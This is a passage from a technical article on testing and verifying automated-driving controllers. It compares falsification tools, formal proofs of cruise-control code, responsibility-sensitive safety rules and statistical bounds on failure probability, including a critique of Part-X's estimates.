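
score = max(peak engine speed − 3,000, 50 − top speed in the first eight seconds)

If the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm and the car reaches 40, the score is max(1,000, 10) = 1,000. If the car reaches 49 instead, the score is max(1,000, 1), which is still 1,000. The extra speed doesn't change the score until the engine's peak is within a few rpm of its limit. ForeSee avoids this problem by working on one part of the requirement at a time, so it never compares rpm with speed. Random search is also unaffected, because it doesn't use the score. It found a violation of AT6b in all ten runs with free inputs, while ARIsTEO, which searches a surrogate model for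 low scores, never did. Masking may have contributed to ARIsTEO's result, but so may errors in its surrogate.

In the gearbox model, FalCAuN uses only throttle settings of 0, 50 and 100 and brake settings of 0 and 325, with one choice every two seconds. This suits AT1, whose failures occur at full throttle with no brake, and FalCAuN found a violation in all ten runs with free inputs. FalCAuN never found a violation of AT6b, which needs a gentler throttle (ATheNA's hint aims for an average of 45), possibly because three throttle settings were too few.

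FalCAuN also divides time into steps, and with five-second steps it can misjudge CC4. Suppose the gap between the two cars is below 8 at the start, at least 8 from 0.1 to 9.9 seconds, and below 8 again at 10 seconds. The cars have kept the required gap for almost ten seconds, but a program that treats each five-second step as a unit finds a moment below 8 in both steps and reports that the cars never kept the gap for five seconds. With free inputs, FalCAuN reported violations of CC4 that the organisers' checking program did not confirm. Khandait and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to how FalCAuN handles time.

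Checking only at intervals can also miss real violations. If a program reads the speed every two seconds, a car can exceed the limit for half a second without any reading above it. FalCAuN guards against this by recording the highest and lowest values within each step, but this doesn't work for requirements such as CC4, which place one time condition inside another. FalCAuN can't handle some requirements at all. One for the fuel controller refers to changes within 0.05 seconds, so FalCAuN would have to divide a 50-second test into a thousand steps.

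### Searches in driving simulators

The competition's models are small compared with a complete automated driver. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) tested two neural driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. They started with 120 routes and excluded those on which each system already failed, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser.

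Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, is unrelated to the ForeSee in the competition. It searches a failure-free run for near misses, cuts out a few seconds around each one, and simulates four variants of that clip. A variant may change a nearby road user's vehicle model or steering angle. For comparison, they also ran an exhaustive version for InterFuser, which made clips around nearly every second of every route and took about 43 days of computing time.

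With six-second clips, the exhaustive search found 271 collisions and Foresee found 73, or 27% as many. With ten-second clips, the exhaustive search found 233 and Foresee found 94, or 40%. Foresee examined at most four near misses per route, and with the longer clips it found 14.6 collisions an hour, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search. But with both clip lengths, it missed more than half of the collisions that the exhaustive search found.

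These percentages are rough. Clips around neighbouring seconds overlap, so the exhaustive search may have counted one dangerous moment several times. It also tried only a few variants of each clip, so it probably missed failures too.

Naziri and Stocco also used DriveFuzz, an established tool that looks for failures by changing whole scenarios. They ran it for two rounds, the second only on routes where it had not yet found a failure. After each round, they ran Foresee on the routes where DriveFuzz had still found none. For InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 failures and Foresee found another 31. For Transfuser, the numbers were 37 and 17. So DriveFuzz missed at least 48% of the failures that the two tools found for InterFuser, and at least 31% for Transfuser. DriveFuzz ran for only two rounds, and a longer search might have found some of the failures it missed.

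Some collisions may not be the driving system's fault. Foresee picks the new steering angle at random from the full range CARLA accepts, so a neighbouring car can swerve into the tested one. In the ten-second tests of InterFuser, about 70 of Foresee's 94 collisions were side collisions with other vehicles. Naziri and Stocco describe their changes as small and realistic, but they don't report how many of the collisions a better driver could have avoided.

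Which of two search methods finds more failures can also depend on the traffic. Chang and colleagues compared the cross-entropy method with a reinforcement learning agent, using each to control a car that tries to make the vehicles behind it crash without crashing itself. Those vehicles used adaptive cruise control with automatic lane changes. Each method ran 1,000 simulations per trial. Averaged over four trials, cross-entropy found 528 counterexamples in a single-lane line of cars, and the agent found 104. On a road with several lanes, cross-entropy found 118 and the agent found 155.

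On the multi-lane road, each simulation took 7.2 seconds for the agent and 2.2 for cross-entropy. The agent found about 77 counterexamples per hour of simulation and cross-entropy about 193, so the ranking also depends on whether the budget counts simulations or time. Finding more counterexamples doesn't necessarily mean finding a wider variety, either. In the single-lane test, the agent found a fifth as many as cross-entropy, but they covered the range of possible crashes slightly more evenly by both of the paper's measures. Both methods found failures in these tests, so the results are evidence about efficiency and variety, not about how often a search finds nothing when failures exist.

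A search that needs many simulations to find a failure could miss it on a smaller budget. Elimelech and colleagues placed three obstacles on a winding track and counted how many arrangements each of eight searches tried before a neural controller crashed, averaged over 20 attempts. On the longest track, uniform random search needed 240 arrangements, a genetic algorithm 211, Bayesian optimisation 156, and the best variant of the paper's proposed planning method 110. On the shortest track, the genetic algorithm needed more arrangements than random search, 96 against 84.

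If one arrangement in 240 makes the car crash, random search has a 66% chance of finding no crashes in 100 tests, so the controller would usually pass. Running 1,500 tests reduces that chance to about 0.2%.

### Misses that nobody has noticed

All these counts depend on at least one search having succeeded, and the steam condenser in ARCH-COMP shows how much can depend on a single tool. Its controller is a neural network that must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second simulation. In 2026, five tools tried to violate this requirement, called SC, with free inputs. None of their fifty runs found a violation, and those runs alone could not show whether one existed.

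A violation of SC does exist. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool called FReaK found one in each of its ten runs, using about 45 simulations on average, and that the checking program confirmed the violations. FReaK fits a surrogate model to the simulations, computes which states the surrogate can reach, and solves an optimisation problem to find the worst run among them. The benchmark was the same in 2026, but FReaK did not take part. The other five tools had found nothing in 2025 either. With constrained inputs, no tool has reported a violation of SC in either year, so it is still unknown whether one exists in that smaller parameter space.

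The five tools were not independent, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent tools would have been. ARIsTEO and ATheNA use the toolbox S-TaLiRo, and Ψ-TaLiRo is a version of S-TaLiRo in another programming language. Tools that share code or rely on the same score are likely to miss the same failures.

Known miss rates don't show how often a search would miss failures in a production controller. On AT1 and CC4, 53% and 70% of the recorded runs with constrained inputs missed a failure, but these are hard requirements from a benchmark that the participants chose, and a production controller may be easier or harder to break. When no search finds a violation, the results don't show whether none exists or every search missed it. For example, no tool has found a violation in either year of the requirement for SB2, an artificial model that the organisers added in 2025.

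## Can a formal proof supply the missing guarantee?

Formal verification could in principle settle a case like SB2, where no search has found a violation, because it covers every scenario in a mathematical model at once. It treats the speeds, the gap and the front car's behaviour as unknowns and checks whether any values of these unknowns lead to a violation. If none do, every scenario that the model describes is safe, including those that nobody thought of simulating. In the same way, nobody has to try out numbers to know that x² + 1 is never negative.

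Reachability analysis computes every state a system can reach and checks whether any is unsafe. Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a model. Bounded model checking does so only for a fixed number of steps, so it can miss failures that occur later. Vladislav Nenchev, a co-author of the 2021 cruise-control study, has used it on the code of cruise controllers. The running time of bounded model checking generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, according to *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a method that has to look only one step ahead.

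### From one step to every step

Three numbers describe the traffic situation in their cruise-control model: the host's speed v, the front car's speed w and the gap h. The controller chooses an acceleration a every 0.2 seconds, and the front car has some acceleration b. After a step of length t, the new values are:

v + t·a

w + t·b

h + t·(w − v) + ½t²·(b − a)

If both cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 40 m, and the host car brakes at 1 m/s² while the front car brakes at 2 m/s², then in the next state the host car drives at 29.8 m/s, the front car drives at 29.6 m/s, and the gap is 39.98 m.

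The specification requires a headway of at least 0.8 seconds and a gap between 5 and 200 m, with both cars driving at 1 to 130 km/h. Some states meet these requirements even though a violation is already unavoidable. For example, a host car at 30 m/s that is 24 m behind a car at 10 m/s has a headway of exactly 0.8 seconds, but no permitted braking can prevent a violation at the next step.

The first task is therefore to compute a safe set. An algorithm starts with all states that meet the requirements and removes those from which the front car can force a violation, whatever the host does. It then removes the states from which the front car can force the system into an already removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set, which means that from each of them the host has at least one permitted action that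 keeps it inside the set. Describing the set here takes between 79 and 546 linear inequalities, depending on how sharply the road bends.

The second task is to check the code. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, assumes that the current state can be anywhere in the safe set and that the front car can do anything within its limits. It translates the program into a logical formula and searches for values that would take the next state out of the set. If no such values exist, one step from a safe state always leads to another safe state. By induction, a car that starts in the safe set stays there for as long as it drives, although CBMC has examined only one 0.2-second step.

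This check would find the flaw in Controller B, the invented controller that fails only when the starting gap is 83.217 m. The number appears in a condition in B's code, so CBMC can take it from there instead of finding it by luck. However, B has to remember the starting gap, and Nenchev and colleagues explain that the checker must be free to vary such stored values too, which makes the safe set harder to compute. If the engineers left B's stored gap fixed at 60 m, the proof would miss the flaw.

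### Seven controllers

Nenchev and colleagues applied the method to four cruise controllers and three lane-keeping controllers, and two of the seven passed.

| Controller | Task | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Cruise | 10 | Counterexample | 3.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Cruise | 15 | Counterexample | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | Cruise | 5,521 | Proved | 6.1 |
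| Neural network | Cruise | 1,672 | Counterexample | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | Lane | 8 | Counterexample | 2.5 |
| Geometric | Lane | 12 | Counterexample | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | Lane | 1,521 | Proved | 7.8 |

A model-predictive controller plans a few steps ahead and chooses the best plan that respects its limits. Both model-predictive controllers that passed use the same equations as the proof. The cruise version also receives the front car's acceleration for the coming step, which the proportional controller and the Intelligent Driver Model do not. The cruise controllers that failed all braked too little when the headway was short and the front car braked as hard as the model allows.

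CBMC may start a counterexample from any state in the safe set, including one that the controller would never reach by itself. Leaving the set means only that the front car could now force a violation. Two of the paper's formulas also appear to contain errors. As printed, the proportional controller accelerates when it is too close, and the Intelligent Driver Model brakes harder as the gap grows. If the tested code contained the same errors, the failures reveal little about the two designs.

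Code length hardly affected verification time, since 5,521 lines took only about twice as long as 10. The neural network was much harder to verify, even though its hidden layer has only 30 neurons. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, which allows up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. CBMC alone reached its one-hour limit. Nenchev and colleagues then divided the work between two tools. They used CBMC to check the supporting code, first with the real network in two selected states and then with a three-neuron stand-in. They checked the real network with Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks, which took about a minute.

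Computation time also grows with the number of variables in the model. One of the lane-keeping controllers keeps a running total of its past errors, and adding this total to the model doubled the time needed to compute a safe set, from about 30 seconds to a minute. For models with many more variables or strongly nonlinear equations, the computation can become infeasible.

### Complete for the model, but not for the car

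Favrin and colleagues pointed out that a method can be complete for its model without being complete for the software in the car. (Some writers on verification call this kind of completeness "soundness".) A proof covers the finished car only if everything it assumes about the car and its surroundings is true.

The cruise-control proof relies on at least five kinds of assumption:

- **Vehicle dynamics.** The engine and brakes deliver the acceleration that the controller requests. In bends, the proof also assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8. On a bend with a radius of 167 m, this allows a speed of 36 m/s. On ice with a coefficient of 0.2, the car would slide at anything above 18 m/s.
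- **Sensors.** The controller always has complete and accurate information about its surroundings.
- **Timing.** The controller produces a command every 0.2 seconds, and the car carries it out at once.
- **Compiler.** CBMC checks the source code, whereas the car runs machine code that a compiler has produced from it. The two must behave alike, including in how they round numbers.
- **Other drivers.** The front car never brakes harder than 2 m/s².

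The last assumption is easy to break. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 24 m, the smallest that the specification allows. If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² and the host at its limit of 4 m/s², the gap grows. But the 2021 study allowed for a front car that brakes at 7.86 m/s². The gap then shrinks by ½(7.86 − 4)t², or 1.93t², and even if the host brakes fully from the first moment, the cars collide after about 3.5 seconds, with the host at about 16 m/s and the front car at about 2 m/s. This can happen without a bug in the code or an error in the proof, because the proof does not apply to a front car that brakes this hard.

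Timing can cause the same problem. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) checks one set of cruise-control code on models of three vehicles. These models include more of the hardware: how far the sensors can see, small disturbances to the car's speed, and the delay before the car carries out a command. The model-predictive controller passed on the two vehicles with delays of 0.2 and 0.1 seconds but failed on the third, which has a delay of 0.4 seconds. A manufacturer could therefore prove the code safe for the first vehicle, install it in the third, and have an unsafe car. The third vehicle also responds slightly less to a braking command, but Nenchev attributes the failure to the delay.

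The neural controller passed only on the vehicle with the shortest delay. In the seven-controller study, a network of the same size with the same amount of supporting code failed. The results probably differ partly because Nenchev assumed that the front car brakes at no more than 1 m/s². At that rate, a car takes half a minute to stop from 30 m/s.

The richer models also take more computation. To represent a delay, a model must track commands that the car has not yet carried out. Describing the safe sets took between 3,642 and 9,460 inequalities, and the largest took half an hour to compute. Nenchev warns that longer delays greatly increase the computation, and that large disturbances may leave no safe set.

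### Checking the assumptions while driving

A runtime monitor is a program that can check whether a proof's assumptions hold during a drive. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies this idea to Autoware, an open-source driving system that companies and researchers use on real vehicles. The study concerns the component that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path of waypoints with target speeds.

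This component's control laws are too complicated for the proof assistant KeYmaera X, so Ishii worked with a simpler model instead of proving anything about the code directly. He adapted a model of a ground robot heading for a waypoint, which allows any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions at every step. He proved that the vehicle then always stays within a set margin of an arc to the waypoint, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is within that margin of the waypoint itself.

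The theorem covers Autoware only while Autoware's commands meet the conditions. To find out how often they do, Ishii set 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and ran each in two simulators. He divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each leading to one waypoint, and ran the monitor on them. With margins of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 83.9% of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more realistic one met every condition and reached the waypoint. No stretch met every condition and then missed its waypoint.

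Even in simulation, the proof did not apply to about one stretch in six with the first simulator and more than one in five with the second. The true shares may be higher, because Ishii excluded tasks that failed, and in the more realistic simulator the failures tended to occur in very tight bends. The absence of misses was also observed in experiments rather than proved. A second theorem establishes that some sequence of commands brings the vehicle to the waypoint, but not that Autoware will issue those commands.

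Neither theorem covers other road users, so both would hold even if the vehicle hit a parked car while following its path precisely. Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

According to Ishii, the monitor is fast enough to run during a drive. But when it detects that a condition no longer holds, the car still needs something safe to do. For this, Nenchev suggests using the safe sets from his method to supervise an existing cruise controller. The supervisor could overrule any command that would take the car out of the safe set, as long as the model behind the set is accurate.

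### A proof about driving rules

Other drivers are the hardest part of the surroundings to model because they can drive badly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) addresses this by specifying how badly a careful driver must expect others to behave. Its model, by researchers at the driving technology company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It guarantees that a car that follows the rules will not cause a crash, but not that the car will never be in one.

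On a single lane, the main rule concerns the distance to the car in front. Suppose the front car brakes at up to B. The rear car may take a response time ρ to react, during which it accelerates at up to A, and it then brakes at b or more. If v is the rear car's speed and w the front car's, the smallest safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + ρA)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the front car needs. With ρ = 0, this becomes the check on starting states in the 2021 cruise-control study.

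Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. We can prove by induction over time that it never hits the front car. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe, so a dangerous period must come first. When such a period begins, the gap is still just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision. The period therefore ends without one, and the same argument applies to the next.

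The guarantee depends on the values chosen for the four parameters. For two cars at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, A = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s², the safe distance is 60 m if the front car's maximum braking, B, is 6 m/s². It rises to 78 m if B is 7.86 m/s², and to 135 m if there is no limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a front car that brakes harder than B invalidates the proof, and that a very high B makes the car so defensive that it obstructs normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, which would clarify who is to blame for a crash but would not stop a driver from braking harder than the regulation assumes.

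The proof also covers only the rules, so someone still has to show that a car's code follows them, for example with a method like Nenchev's. The rules assume that the measured distance is correct, so a car that does not detect a stopped lorry will not respond to it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate, statistical problem. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate this, provided at least two independent sensing systems can detect each object. This independence can fail, for example when heavy snow blinds a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

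### How far proofs reach

Advocates of formal proof can point out that it covers untested cases without needing a known limit on how fast scores change. Proofs of small controllers are also quick to repeat. Nenchev's check of a changed cruise controller takes minutes. By contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that after any change to a car's planning software, a record built up over billions of miles has to start again from zero.

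Critics reply that most of a self-driving car is too large to verify formally. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) reports that size was a problem even in verifying just the logic that decides which backup takes over when part of a vehicle control system fails. The model has 69 variables, which would give about 6 × 10²⁰ combinations even if each could take only two values. Attempts at an unbounded check ran out of memory or went on for hours.

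They then limited the check to 70 steps of 10 milliseconds each. With this limit, they could verify all 1,806 single failures and pairs of failures in about 30 hours on 40 processor cores, but only for the first 0.7 seconds of operation. They had also built the model from specification documents, so it would not reveal a programming mistake in the actual control units. Because the model updates all units at the same moment, it can also miss faults that depend on which unit acts first.

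Ordinary control code can be hard to verify too. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, by Westhofen, Berger and Katoen, tested several model checkers on C code generated from automotive controller designs. The existing open-source tools settled at most 20% of the requirements. An extended version of CBMC produced results for 63%, and a commercial tool covered 80%.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended what can be proved about controllers. Nenchev and colleagues proved properties of thousands of lines of code, handled a small neural network, and combined cruise control with lane keeping. Nenchev added delays and limited sensor range, and Ishii connected a proof to a component of a complete driving system. Ishii also cites a study that used model checking on an industrial planner, the part that chooses manoeuvres, but he finds that few studies verify the controller code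 of a practical driving system. None of these results covers a complete driving system.

For such controllers, a proof can give the guarantee that falsification cannot, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Falsification remains useful because it can test the compiled code on the car's own hardware, which the proof's model leaves out. Nenchev and Fritzsch and colleagues, who build such proofs, also describe them as a complement to other testing and evaluation.

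These proofs have helped least with perception, partly because of the size of perception systems and partly because their requirements are hard to state formally. The requirement for a cruise controller is a set of inequalities on speeds and distances. A camera system has to report every pedestrian, and nobody has a formula that defines which images contain one. A proof about the controller can allow for a small, known error in measured speed, but it cannot allow for a sensor that sometimes misses a car unless someone can say how often that happens.

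## Can a failed search be turned into a bound on the probability of failure?

Statisticians can limit how often an event happens even if they have never seen it, provided they know how the observations were made. Suppose a controller fails in a share p of the scenarios in a base distribution, and testers draw n scenarios from it independently. As with uniform random search, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of p makes this probability less than 5%, then n passes in a row would be a surprising result for that value, and the testers reject it. The values they keep satisfy

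(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05

Taking logarithms shows that p is then at most ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. If a controller passes all 1,500 tests, its failure probability is therefore at most 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

The 95% confidence level means that if a controller's true failure probability is above 3/n, the method will wrongly clear it at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a particular controller is 95% likely to be below the limit, because that also depends on how common bad controllers were before testing. Raising the confidence to 99% with the same number of tests only increases the limit to 4.6/n. Halving the limit at the same confidence takes twice as many tests.

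We can apply this to AT1, the ARCH-COMP requirement that limits a car's speed to 120. Uniform random search found no violation in 15,000 simulations with constrained inputs, so at most about 2 in 10,000 of the possible inputs violate AT1. Other tools did find violations, which is consistent with this bound. If one in 100 million inputs fails, as in the earlier rough calculation, the failing share is 20,000 times smaller than the bound. Random testing would need 300 million simulations without a violation to lower the bound that far.

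### Thirty billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that counting miles cannot establish a car's safety. They prove that an event with probability p below 0.1 has at least an e⁻², or 13.5%, chance of never occurring in 1/p independent samples. The proof uses the inequality 1 − p ≥ e⁻²ᵖ, which gives (1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻². The inequality is loose, and the actual chance is between 35% and 37%. A car that crashes once in 1,000 hours on average therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of completing a 1,000-hour test without a crash, which is the same result a car that never crashes would get.

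"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the probability of a fatal accident with a human driver at one in a million per hour. Its target for machines is a thousand times safer, one fatality in 10⁹ hours. At 30 miles per hour, 10⁹ hours is 30 billion miles. By the paper's lemma, even that distance leaves considerable doubt about whether a car meets the target. Bringing the 3/n limit down to the target requires 90 billion miles without a single fatality. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about 340 years to cover that distance.

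The limit also applies only to the kind of driving tested. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company could collect miles on empty roads, where no other road user challenges the car.

A code change resets the count of miles because those miles are evidence about the old program. The new program may fail in situations that the old one handled, and the earlier miles did not test it. Replaying recorded drives helps with perception software, because the camera images depend little on how the software interprets them. It helps much less with planning software, because if the new planner brakes where the old one did not, the drivers behind would react differently, and the recording does not show how.

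Engineers can still use part of the old version's test record if they can prove that the change rarely affects the controller's behavior. If the new version behaves differently in at most a share q of ordinary scenarios, its failure probability is at most the old version's plus q. For a target failure probability of one in 10⁹, however, q would also have to be about that small.

Tests are easier to repeat in a simulator, but engineers who fix the failures found in a set of scenarios can't get a valid bound on the probability of failure by rerunning that set. They have fitted the controller to those scenarios, so they need to draw new ones at random.

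### Why guided runs do not count

The calculation assumes that every test has the same probability of failing and that the tests are independent. A falsification search violates both assumptions by design, because it uses earlier scores to choose each new scenario.

Suppose a controller fails in 1% of the parameter space. A search tries 100 random scenarios, then spends its other 1,400 runs near the lowest-scoring one, where the controller happens to be safe. The search finds nothing if the first 100 scenarios all pass, which happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Someone who applied the formula to all 1,500 runs would then report a limit of 0.2%, a fifth of the true value. The formula is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time, but here it would be wrong 37% of the time.

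Only independent random runs count toward a bound on the probability of failure. ConBO-LS, one of the methods in ARCH-COMP, samples 100 points before it starts to learn from the scores. If it draws them independently and uniformly and they all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the input space fails. The later runs do not lower this limit, because the method uses earlier scores to choose them.

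A guided search that finds no failure may still be stronger evidence than the same number of random runs that find none, because guided searches often find failures sooner. How much stronger depends on how well the search works on that controller, which nobody knows in advance. Pedrielli and colleagues say that interpreting such a result is an important open question, and that it is hard even for searches that measure how thoroughly they have covered the space.

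One can treat each complete search as a single test. If ten independent searches of the same controller all find nothing, the chance that one such search finds a failure is below 26% with 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. This bound is valid, but only for the search's success rate, which could be low either because the controller has no failures or because the search is bad at finding them.

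### Volume and probability

Uniform random runs give a valid bound on the fraction of the parameter space's volume where the controller fails. That fraction equals the probability of failure on the road only if every part of the space is equally common in traffic.

Suppose engineers vary the front car's braking from 0 to 8 m/s², and a controller fails when the braking exceeds 7.84 m/s². The failing share of the range is 2%. If drivers brake that hard in one scenario in 100,000, the probability of failure is 0.001%. Now suppose another controller fails when the starting gap is between 20 and 24 m, which is 2% of a range from 0 to 200 m. If a tenth of scenarios in dense traffic start with such a gap, the probability of failure there is 10%. The two controllers have the same failing share, but the second is ten thousand times more likely to fail.

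The share also depends on the ranges the engineers choose. If they extend the range of gaps to 400 m, the second controller's failing share halves, although the car is no safer. Similarly, in AT1, full throttle without braking takes up a tiny part of the input space, but drivers do it whenever they want to go fast.

### How Part-X estimates the failing share

Part-X is the only tool in ARCH-COMP 2026 that reported bounds on the failing share. It is also a guided search, but it keeps track of which parts of the parameter space look safe. With the competition's settings, it works as follows:

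1. Part-X cuts the parameter space in half along one number, such as the starting gap, which it picks at random.
2. It makes sure that each half contains at least 20 simulated scenarios, spread over the region. It then adds 20 more, one at a time, where the results so far suggest that a lower score is likely.
3. It fits a separate surrogate to each region. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested scenario a predicted score and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is zero at tested scenarios and grows with the distance from them.
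4. It draws 500 points in the region, 20 times over, and uses the surrogate to calculate a plausible range of scores at each point. If the whole range is above zero everywhere, Part-X labels the region as satisfying the specification. If the whole range is below zero everywhere, it labels the region as violating. Otherwise it cuts the region in half again.
5. In each round, it also spends 50 simulations on regions that already have a label, mainly where the surrogate gives failure the highest probability. If the new results contradict a label, Part-X withdraws it.
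6. It stops after 2,000 simulations, or earlier if every remaining region has a label or is too small to cut. It then uses the surrogates to estimate the failing volume.

For example, a predicted score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a range from about 0.11 to 0.89, which is compatible with a satisfying region. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the range starts at −0.09, so the region stays undecided. The points in step 4 take little compute because Part-X doesn't simulate them, but a wrong surrogate gives wrong predictions at all of them.

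Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the volume that Part-X labels wrongly. They assume that the score is smooth within each region and that the settings of the Gaussian process are known, although in practice Part-X has to estimate them. For a region with n simulations, the error term in their guarantee is

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n

Here α is the chosen significance level, and p is a probability from the surrogate. With n = 40, α = 0.05 and p = 0.5, δ is 0.30. The guarantee for several regions holds with a probability of at least the product of their values of 1 − δ. For ten such regions, this lower bound is 3%, which is too low to be useful. With a thousand simulations in each region, δ would fall to about 0.02.

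The 2023 journal version of Pedrielli and colleagues' paper nevertheless describes Part-X as providing "formal functional performance guarantees". A thesis by Khandait, who helped develop Part-X, describes the method's results as estimates, which fits these numbers better.

The earlier version also interprets the failing volume as the probability that a failing input exists, but these are different quantities. If a controller fails in a millionth of the space, its failing volume is 0.000001, but the probability that a failing input exists is 1.

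Pedrielli and colleagues suggest that Part-X could also evaluate other search tools, using their finished simulations to divide up the space without running new ones. This comes closest to turning a failed search into a number, but the result still depends on the surrogates. If the other tool ran most of its simulations in one small area, Part-X would have too few results to label the regions elsewhere.

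### A case where the estimate works

Part-X did well on a simplified model of the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. The parameters are three starting angles, and the score is the aircraft's lowest altitude during the first 15 seconds. For each of several starting altitudes, Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per run. They compared the results with those of 250,000 uniform random simulations.

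At a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated the failing share at 687 in a million, and random sampling estimated it at 679 in a million. At 2,338.4 feet, random sampling found no failures, which puts an upper bound of 12 in a million on the share. Part-X found failures in 4 of its 50 runs and estimated the share at about 3 in a million, which is consistent with that bound.

This problem suits a surrogate unusually well because there are only three numbers to vary and the lowest score that Part-X found rises by almost exactly one foot for every extra foot of starting altitude, from −38 feet at 2,300 feet to +62 feet at 2,400. The paper states that no failure is possible at 2,400 feet and cites 250,000 random simulations without one. Those simulations alone are still consistent with a failing share of up to 12 in a million, so the margin of 62 feet is better evidence.

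The paper's 95% bounds match the average of the 50 estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, cut off at zero. They show how much the estimate varies between runs of Part-X, but not the errors that all the runs share. Such errors can matter. For Himmelblau's function, a standard test problem with two inputs, the 50 runs gave almost identical estimates of the failing area, about 17.65. A random estimate, reportedly from 150,000 points, gave 17.03. Its standard error should be only about 0.1 with that many points, so the difference is much larger than the spread of either method would suggest.

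### Bounds of zero

Some of Part-X's bounds in Khandait and colleagues' 2026 competition report cannot be right. For example, CCx requires all neighbouring cars in a line of five to stay more than 7.5 apart for the first 50 seconds. With free inputs, Part-X found violations in nine of ten runs, and the organisers' checking program confirmed them, yet the report lists both bounds on the failing share as zero.

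The same problem occurs for AT52 when the inputs are constrained. AT52 requires a gearbox that shifts into second gear to stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. Part-X found confirmed violations in all ten runs, but both bounds are again zero. Uniform random search needed about 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that about 1.3% of the inputs fail.

Other requirements allow the same comparison. With constrained inputs, all the tools search the same signals, so the random runs give an independent estimate of the share of signals that cause a failure. In the table, this estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of random simulations, assuming each run stopped at its first failure.

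| Requirement | Failures in random simulations | Estimated failing share | Part-X's 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 in 15,000 | below 0.02% | 0 to 0.056% |
| AT52 | 10 in 741 | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54 | 10 in 479 | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6b | 10 in 4,722 | 0.2% | 3.4% to 19.7% |
| CC4 | 0 in 15,000 | below 0.02% | 0 to 0 |
| CC5 | 10 in 374 | 2.7% | 20.9% to 59.0% |
| CCx | 6 in about 8,380 | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |

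The bounds for AT1 and AT54 are compatible with the random runs. The bounds are too low for AT52 and CCx, and too high for AT6b and CC5. If at least 3.4% of inputs violated AT6b, random search would need at most about 29 simulations on average to find a violation, but it needed 472.

Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these results in depth and do not explain how they calculated the bounds, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One possible cause of the zeros is that Part-X estimates volume from a finite sample of points. The competition's settings give 10,000 points, in 20 batches of 500. If one input in a million fails, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 random points include no failing input, in which case the estimate is zero.

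This could explain the result for CC4, where few inputs fail, but it can't by itself explain the result for AT52. If 1.3% of the inputs fail, about 130 of 10,000 points should fail, so the surrogates must have predicted a pass at those points. That is plausible because the score for AT52 depends only on the gear and changes in jumps, while a Gaussian process of this kind assumes a smooth function within each region.

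A surrogate can miss a failure that Part-X has already simulated. It predicts a negative score at that exact scenario, but perhaps only in a small area around it. In the constrained format for the line of cars, throttle and brake each have 20 settings, so a scenario has 40 numbers. Even a region that covers half the range of every number contains only about a trillionth of the volume, so 10,000 random points would almost certainly miss it.

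Part-X also has too few simulations to divide such a space finely. With 2,000 simulations and 20 new ones for every undecided region, it can examine at most 100 of them. Dividing the space once along each of the 40 numbers would produce about a trillion regions.

If the organisers calculated the bounds from the spread between runs, as in the F-16 study, this would also explain why the upper bound is exactly zero. Ten estimates of zero have no spread, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The 3/n limit is always above zero, and would still be 0.03% after 10,000 simulated passes.

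The definition of failing volume may explain the bounds that are too high. Pedrielli and colleagues count a point as failing if a chosen quantile of its predicted score is below zero. With a low quantile, this includes points where the surrogate predicts a pass but the prediction is uncertain. In the F-16 study, the choice of quantile made no difference because the surrogates' predictions had very little uncertainty. The uncertainty is probably much greater with many more inputs and fewer simulations.

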